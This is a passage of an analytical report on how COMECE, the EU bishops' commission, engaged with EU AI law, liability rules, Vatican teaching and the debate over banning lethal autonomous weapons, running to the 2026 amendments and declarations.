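Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the Act in December 2023. In the statement that Jamnik signed in January 2024 and COMECE released on 2 February, the Commission on Ethics welcomed it as "a genuine attempt to chart the future of the digital world". In its press release, COMECE welcomed the law's "recent adoption", but Parliament did not vote on the final law until 13 March, and the Council followed in May. Member states' ambassadors endorsed the text on the day of the release, which may explain the wording. In June 2026, COMECE was still describing its statement as a response to the Act's adoption.

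Jamnik's text lists eleven points for the law's implementation and further development, including that AI should serve and protect people and their environment and never be a source of biased or discriminatory decisions. Two other points restate COMECE's distinction between people and machines. Jamnik also asks for protection of democracy and the rule of law, for the principles of Catholic social teaching, and for risk assessment and technical documentation in line with the precautionary principle. A further group of principles, including transparency and accountability, comes from the Rome Call.

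This document is much vaguer than the 2020 submission. Its list contains nothing specific about children, care robots or third-party assessment, and most of its points would fit almost any version of the Act. By then there was little chance of changing the law, but the guidance on implementing it could still be influenced. An official writing that guidance would have found more to use in the 2020 text.

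In the statement, COMECE was more specific about liability. It expected the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in September 2022, to complement the Act, strengthen consumers' trust and help them claim compensation.

### Who pays when AI does harm

The AI Liability Directive would have helped people who had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases they could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output, unless the company showed otherwise. COMECE had suggested something similar in 2020, when it proposed reversing the burden of proof "at least in certain specific cases". The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

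COMECE had more success with the Product Liability Directive, which sets the EU's strict liability rules for defective products. It had suggested adding "software" to the definition of a product, and the 2024 revision did so. The new rules apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. They also let courts order disclosure of evidence, and presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

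The revised directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it does not fully replace the withdrawn proposal. A patient hurt by faulty diagnostic software can claim under it, but a job applicant rejected by a biased system generally cannot, and would have to rely on discrimination law or national rules on fault.

### The 2026 amendments

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk AI. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reports that the Commission cited slow implementation by member states and companies' need for time to adapt. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called the delay urgent because the technical standards would not be ready.

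Parliament and Council provisionally agreed on 7 May 2026 to delay the high-risk requirements, according to *The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS. The requirements for listed uses will apply from December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2028. A company selling the voter-influencing system described above will therefore not have to meet the requirements before the French presidential election in spring 2027.

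The same amendments added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes them as covering AI that generates intimate images of people without their explicit consent, such as "nudifier" apps, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material.

COMECE welcomed the bans. In *Brussels bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps days before Pope Leo’s AI encyclical*, Camara (2026) quotes Ladenburger calling the bans "legally justified" and describing nudifier apps as "a form of technological exploitation that objectifies the person". Alessandro Calcagno, COMECE's assistant general secretary, recalled what COMECE had written about children in 2020.

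COMECE does not seem to have commented publicly on the delay. Camara's article reports the delay but no reaction from COMECE. ICN's *EU Bishops issue declaration on Artificial Intelligence* summarises the bishops' October 2026 declaration as recognising the efforts already made to regulate AI, and it does not mention the postponement. The apparent silence is surprising because the postponed duties include the human oversight and risk management that COMECE had supported. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, told Camara that he would have preferred no extension.

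### Requests and results

| COMECE's request | What the EU enacted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding requirements for high-risk AI (2020) | In the AI Act of 2024, but postponed in 2026 to December 2027 and 2028 | Met, with a delay on which COMECE seems not to have commented |
| Judge the use, not the sector (2020) | No general sector test, but a fixed list of uses alongside regulated products | Partly met |
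| Assess each application on four levels (2020) | Different rules for different risks, without individual assessment of every system | Partly met |
| Strong protection for children (2020) | A ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age; since December 2026, bans on nudifier apps and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material | Largely met; COMECE welcomed the 2026 bans |
| Conditions for biometric identification in public (2020) | A ban on real-time police use, with exceptions | Met |
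| Visible, predictable and terminable care robots (2020) | No specific rule, but people must generally be able to know that they are dealing with AI | Partly met |
| No new EU agency (2020) | An AI Office within the European Commission and a board of member states | Largely met |
| Explicit mention of churches as stakeholders (2020) | An advisory forum for industry, civil society and academia, with no mention of churches | Not met |
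| No use of the word "autonomy" for AI (2020) | A legal definition of AI that refers to "varying levels of autonomy" | Not met |
| Software as a product in liability law (2020) | In the revised Product Liability Directive | Met |
| An easier burden of proof for victims (2020), and the AI Liability Directive (2024) | Some help in the revised Product Liability Directive; AI Liability Directive withdrawn | Partly met |
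| Cover private users (2022) | No duties for people using AI for purely personal purposes | Not met |
| No exhaustive high-risk list (2022) | A fixed list that the European Commission can extend | Partly met |
| The strictest rules for life-and-death decisions (2022) | No separate category, though emergency triage of patients is on the high-risk list | Partly met |
| Independent assessment before sale (2022) | Self-assessment for most listed uses | Mostly not met |

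### Did COMECE influence the law?

The table shows a fair amount of agreement between COMECE and the EU, but this is poor evidence of influence because so many others wanted the same things. The White Paper consultation drew more than 1,250 responses, and eight of the eleven that Galassini studied supported amending the Product Liability Directive. The Commission had raised the question of amending it in the questionnaire. The 2021 proposal drew 304 pieces of feedback, according to the legal news site JD Supra, and Agence Europe's *MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments to protect fundamental rights* reports that MEPs then tabled some 3,000 amendments. Doubts about the risk categories were also common. The EESC's *Regulation on artificial intelligence*, an opinion from the EU's advisory body of employers, workers and civil society groups, raised them.

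The timing also does not support the claim that COMECE influenced the Act. The rule on influencing voters closely matches COMECE's 2020 answer, but the German bishops' office had also named AI in democratic decision-making as high-risk. Parliament's committees put the category in their text in May 2023, before COMECE issued its voting advice. COMECE could have persuaded someone earlier, in a meeting that left no public record.

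The 2026 delay has a more obvious explanation: The Parliament Magazine's *Pope Leo preaches to the Brussels choir* reports that it followed "a major industry lobbying effort". Camara (2026), in *Pope Leo's AI vision mirrors Europe's own rules*, reports the European Commission's view that the pope's call reflected principles already embedded in the EU's approach. The Commission did not present its rules as a response to Catholic teaching.

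Requests that few others made are a better test of COMECE's influence, because a match between them and the law is less likely to be coincidence. In Galassini's comparison, only COMECE advised against the word "autonomy" and complained that the White Paper had not mentioned churches. The EU acted on neither point. COMECE may still have strengthened support for popular proposals, but nothing in the public record shows that the law would have been different without it.

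## Vatican teaching in COMECE's AI statements, and the case of autonomous weapons

COMECE started work on AI before the Vatican had published much about it. Its paper *Robotisation of Life* came out in 2019, a year before the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. COMECE's argument about freedom and responsibility therefore predates the Rome Call, although both rest on older Catholic teaching about the human person.

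Even the 2020 submission draws little on Vatican teaching. In its annex, COMECE cites one Vatican text, a statement on robotics by the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, to support its point that AI systems are not free in the way people are. The other footnotes refer to EU, German and Council of Europe documents. The annex does not mention the Rome Call, though COMECE had attended the Vatican workshop that launched it four months earlier, according to the Nigerian news site Choice Flame (2020).

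This changed in January 2024, when the statement Jamnik signed cited both the Rome Call and Pope Francis's message on AI for the World Day of Peace on 1 January. In October 2026 COMECE's assembly made an encyclical on AI the theme of its whole meeting.

### The Rome Call

The Pontifical Academy for Life published the Rome Call in February 2020 under its president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia. It had invited the leaders of Microsoft and IBM, as The Tablet's *Church body recommends restrictions on artificial intelligence* reported. Both companies signed, along with the academy itself, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government's innovation ministry. The signatories endorsed six principles:

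- **Transparency:** developers should be able to explain their AI systems.
- **Inclusion:** AI should take account of everyone's needs and benefit everyone.
- **Responsibility:** those who design and deploy AI should answer for it.
- **Impartiality:** developers should not create or act on bias.
- **Reliability:** AI systems should work dependably.
- **Security and privacy:** AI systems should be secure and respect users' privacy.

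One of the more concrete recommendations, according to Catholic News Agency's *Pontifical Academy for Life, tech companies call for ethical use of AI*, is that people should know when they are interacting with a machine, which the AI Act now generally requires. But the Rome Call is voluntary, so a company that signs it takes on no legal duty, and a person harmed by that company's software cannot sue under it.

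### What the Vatican has since added

Francis went further in his 2024 peace message and asked for a binding international treaty on AI. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) is a doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence, written mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. Most of it is about what intelligence is. On regulation, the Vatican argues that companies and other legal entities should remain accountable for how they use AI. It also warns about a few powerful companies controlling the main AI applications, and repeats Francis's call to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons.

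Pope Leo XIV made concentrated power a larger theme in *Magnifica humanitas*, his first encyclical, published on 25 May 2026. According to Pisonero Hernández in *Pope warns against risk of dehumanisation linked to AI*, he writes that large companies, rather than states, often control platforms, data and computing power, and that AI tends to strengthen those who already have money, expertise and data. He also complains that rules develop more slowly than the technology.

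Leo's remedy is partly legal. In a speech that the Vatican (2026) published in August, he quoted the encyclical's demand for strong laws, independent oversight, users who understand the technology, and politicians who do not give up their responsibility. He added that oversight can work at local, national and international level, and that no single ideology or interest should dictate the values built into AI. This approach is more political than the Rome Call, which depended on companies agreeing to behave well.

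### The October 2026 declaration

Bishop Paul Tighe, secretary of the Vatican's culture and education department, gave the main speech when the assembly opened in Brussels on 14 October. Two days later the bishops adopted a two-page declaration, "Europe's responsibility in the time of Artificial Intelligence". COMECE published it on 19 October. ICN, which carried COMECE's release, gives eight principles that the bishops want the EU and its member states to apply and to promote abroad. In slightly shortened form, they are:

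1. Human dignity and human agency come first.
2. The common good, solidarity, subsidiarity, care for creation and justice should guide innovation.
3. Responsibility, transparency and accountability should accompany AI.
4. AI must not become a source of discrimination, exclusion or manipulation.
5. AI must not diminish or displace the uniqueness of the human person, or reduce people to data or commodities.
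6. The digital and technological commons need responsible governance.
7. Democracy and the rule of law need protection.
8. AI must contribute to peace and human fraternity.

Much of this repeats Jamnik's list from 2024, which also covered discrimination, democracy, Catholic social teaching, transparency and the difference between people and machines. The sixth principle is new. "Commons" probably means shared resources such as open data and open-source software, but COMECE's release does not define the word. The eighth is also new as a separate principle, although Jamnik had cited a papal peace message.

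Jamnik had made more technical requests, for risk assessment and technical documentation in line with the precautionary principle, but COMECE's release on the declaration mentions none of these. Nor does it mention legal personality for machines, the binding AI treaty that COMECE endorsed in February 2024, or the moratorium on research into self-conscious machines. The moratorium therefore looks like a proposal from the Commission on Ethics that the assembly has not taken up.

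The bishops also want Europe to act "with urgency, ambition and responsibility" to strengthen its digital capacities and take part in designing AI, and to lead on international governance. PCH24.pl's *Biskupi w Unii Europejskiej apelują w sprawie AI. Konkretne postulaty* (2026) explains this as a wish for the EU to do more than react to technology developed elsewhere. *EU-Bischofskommission* (2026), from the German Catholic news agency KNA, puts more emphasis on the EU leading on regulation.

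European capacity could address Leo's worry about concentrated power by making public bodies and smaller firms less dependent on a few foreign companies. But it could also produce a few large European companies with similar power. COMECE says in its release that businesses, educational communities and citizens share the responsibility with the EU institutions, but this leaves open who should own the data centres.

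The full assembly's vote gives the eight principles more authority than Jamnik's list had, but it probably made the text more general. It is much easier for delegates from more than twenty conferences to agree that AI should not discriminate than to agree on a rule for face recognition.

### Has COMECE become less specific?

COMECE's 2020 submission made legal proposals that suited the Vatican's principles, but there is little sign that COMECE started from those principles. The Rome Call presents responsibility as an ideal, while COMECE proposed adding software to the Product Liability Directive and, in some cases, reversing the burden of proof. The detail of these proposals came mostly from secular experts such as Nevejans and Germany's Data Ethics Commission.

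The description does not fit the later statements well. COMECE's statements have become more general as they have drawn more on Vatican teaching. The fourth principle of 2026 states that AI should not discriminate, but does not specify which systems to check or how. In 2020 COMECE had at least named the data protection rule it wanted monitored.

That does not mean Rome caused the change. In 2020 COMECE was answering a questionnaire about a law that did not yet exist, and a declaration by bishops is a different kind of document. Agius (2026) also drew on the encyclical when he spoke for COMECE at the European Parliament in June, so his speech is a useful check. He argued that workers should have a voice in how automation changes their jobs, and that citizens subjected to algorithmic profiling deserve "meaningful recourse". He tied this to the fundamental rights impact assessments that the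 AI Act requires from some users of high-risk AI.

COMECE's experts usually work at a more practical level than the assembly. But Agius also wanted the EU to require "ethical transparency" about the understanding of the human person that an algorithm presupposes, and it is hard to see how a company selling recruitment software, for example, would comply.

The bishops seem to think they have most to offer on ethics. *Evropski škofje* (2026), a report from the assembly in the Slovenian Catholic weekly Družina, describes a general feeling in the discussion that regulation is necessary but fragile without ethical foundations. Focusing on ethics is a reasonable role for bishops, and it leaves COMECE's staff to supply the legal proposals.

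### Do EU rules already match the pope's vision?

The European Commission quickly presented the encyclical as support for its own position. "We could not agree more with the vision of His Holiness", its spokesman Thomas Regnier told EWTN News, a Catholic broadcaster, in a story carried by the National Catholic Register. He had told Agence Europe that in Europe this was "not just a vision, but a reality".

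He is right about the general approach, since Leo wants binding law and the EU has it. The AI Act also contains rules on transparency, human oversight and manipulation that match what the Vatican asks for. The match is weaker on independent oversight, because providers of most listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance before sale, and authorities can only check them later.

The EU has done less about concentrated power. The AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but these duties concern safety and do not limit a company's size. The Digital Markets Act limits how the biggest platforms treat their competitors and users. Neither law moves control of computing power or data away from the companies Leo is worried about.

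Timing is another difficulty. The same EWTN story reports that Parliament was voting to postpone some of the Act's obligations. Postponing them would widen the gap between fast technology and slow rules that Leo had complained about. The Holy See Mission (2026) repeated his complaint at the UN in New York on 19 June. And the Act does not apply to weapons at all.

### The demand for a ban on autonomous weapons

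The Vatican spoke about lethal autonomous weapons before COMECE did, which was not the case with legal personality. The Holy See is a party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its diplomats therefore take part in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons alongside those of other states, while COMECE can only lobby from outside.

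In November 2013 the Holy See warned in *Lethal autonomous weapons and drones* (2013) that ignoring the ethical problems of drones would set a dangerous precedent as the technology spread. Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, the Holy See's observer in Geneva, later asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before they became a reality, according to Glatz's *Vatican official*. By August 2021 the Holy See was arguing that such weapons violate international treaties because they could target civilians by mistake, Catholic Review's *Vatican* (2021) reported.

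The argument about mistakes would count in favour of a weapon that became better than a soldier at telling fighters from civilians. The Holy See also argues that only a human being can make the moral judgement that killing requires, and this argument does not depend on how accurate the weapon is. Francis told the G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being.

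COMECE took up the subject in June 2018 with a roundtable of 15 people from the EU, the military, universities and the Church, which it described in *New Defence Technologies* (2018). The European Commission had just proposed the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development. A working group under Dominique Lambert then wrote COMECE's *Technology at the Service of Peace* (2019), on armed drones and autonomous weapons. According to COMECE's press release, the group asked for transparency about the AI software in these systems, common international standards, and a "clear prohibition" of completely autonomous armed systems without effective human control.

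In 2020 COMECE repeated the demand in its White Paper submission, while noting that the paper did not cover military AI. It called on the EU to "ban completely autonomous armed systems without human supervision for their critical functions", which are usually taken to be selecting and attacking targets. It also wanted the EU to work towards negotiations on a binding treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons. The moral position is the Holy See's, but the wording of the treaty demand is almost identical to that of a European Parliament resolution of September 2018.

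### What EU law covers

The AI Act could not have imposed this ban. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. The legislators reasoned that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is the better place for rules on weapons. The exclusion does not cover civilian use, so if an army's image-recognition software is also sold to the police, the Act applies to the police version.

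The 2021 regulation that set up the European Defence Fund comes closer to COMECE's demand. It bars the Fund from supporting the development of lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack human targets, but lets it pay for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures against such weapons.

This limits only spending, so it is much narrower than a ban. A member state can develop the same weapon with its own money, and a company can sell it, without breaking the Fund's rules. Parliament had been pressing for action on autonomous weapons independently, so there is little reason to credit COMECE with the limit.

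### The UN talks

COMECE needs states to agree on a treaty for a real prohibition, and EU members have disagreed about whether to have one. By 2019 France and Germany had proposed a political declaration, while Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed negotiating a binding instrument, according to *Crunch Time* (2019), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States thought it too early for any concrete measure. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a few opponents can block them.

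The EU makes joint statements in Geneva. One of them, the EEAS's *Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), was about the human element in the use of lethal force. The member states have found it easier to agree that this element matters than to agree on a treaty.

Supporters of a treaty have since made progress in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further consultations on autonomous weapons. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty, but none is in force yet. In Geneva, states gave their group of experts until the convention's review conference in 2026 to work out the elements of a possible instrument.

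### The military case against a ban

Opponents of a ban argue that autonomous weapons can act when people are too slow or communications fail. A ship's defences may have only seconds to stop a missile, too little time for a person to approve each shot. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish its attack alone is more likely to hit its target. The United States has also argued in Geneva that autonomous functions can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians.

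A narrow ban can accommodate some of this. Shooting down a missile does not involve choosing a human target, and COMECE's 2020 wording covered only systems without human supervision. The jammed drone is a harder case. A human still made the decision if the pilot chose a particular tank before losing contact, but not if the drone searches an area and picks its own target, which is the capability some armies want.

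Accountability is a stronger argument for a ban here than it was for civilian robots. When a faulty product injures someone, the victim can at least get compensation under strict liability. But courts generally convict people of war crimes only if they acted with intent or knowledge. A commander who launched a weapon in good faith, and could not have foreseen that it would attack a school bus, may not be guilty of any crime.

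Some also fear that Russia or another adversary would ignore a ban. Inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, because the difference between a supervised weapon and an autonomous one may be a software setting. Supporters of a ban reply that treaties reduced the use of landmines and chemical weapons, despite violations and although major powers did not join the landmine treaty. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided in 2025 to leave that treaty because of the threat from Russia, so they are unlikely to welcome a ban on autonomous weapons.

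### COMECE's wording in 2026

COMECE's latest proposals on military AI reflect this climate. In *A European Security Strategy at the Service of Peace* (2026), published on 2 July, COMECE's secretariat calls stronger European defence "legitimate and necessary". The secretariat drew on COMECE's Commission on EU External Relations, according to the accompanying release (COMECE, 2026). It asks for "meaningful human control" whenever lethal force is used, clear responsibility at each stage of a decision, strict standards for defence research and stronger European guidelines on military technology. The secretariat supports arms control in general, but does not repeat the 2020 call for a ban on autonomous weapons or a treaty against them.

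This may not be a retreat in substance. If humans must control every decision to use lethal force, a weapon that chooses its own human targets is unacceptable. The new wording is broader than the old, because it also covers AI that only recommends targets to a human. But the legal demand is weaker, since a government could claim to meet it with guidelines and keep its weapons programme.

The war in Ukraine is an obvious explanation for the change, but the Vatican's influence may be another. According to the secretariat, Leo called for "robust ethical governance, meaningful human control and clear accountability" in military technology, and its own proposals follow that formula closely. COMECE has not said it dropped the treaty demand, so it may simply have left it out of a short paper on a broader subject.

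Much depends on what "meaningful" means. If an AI system proposes targets and an officer has twenty seconds to approve each one, a human makes every decision but has little chance to notice an error. COMECE's July text does not say how much time or information the officer would need. In June 2026 the World Council of Churches signed a statement calling for a halt to AI that generates targets or supports decisions to attack.
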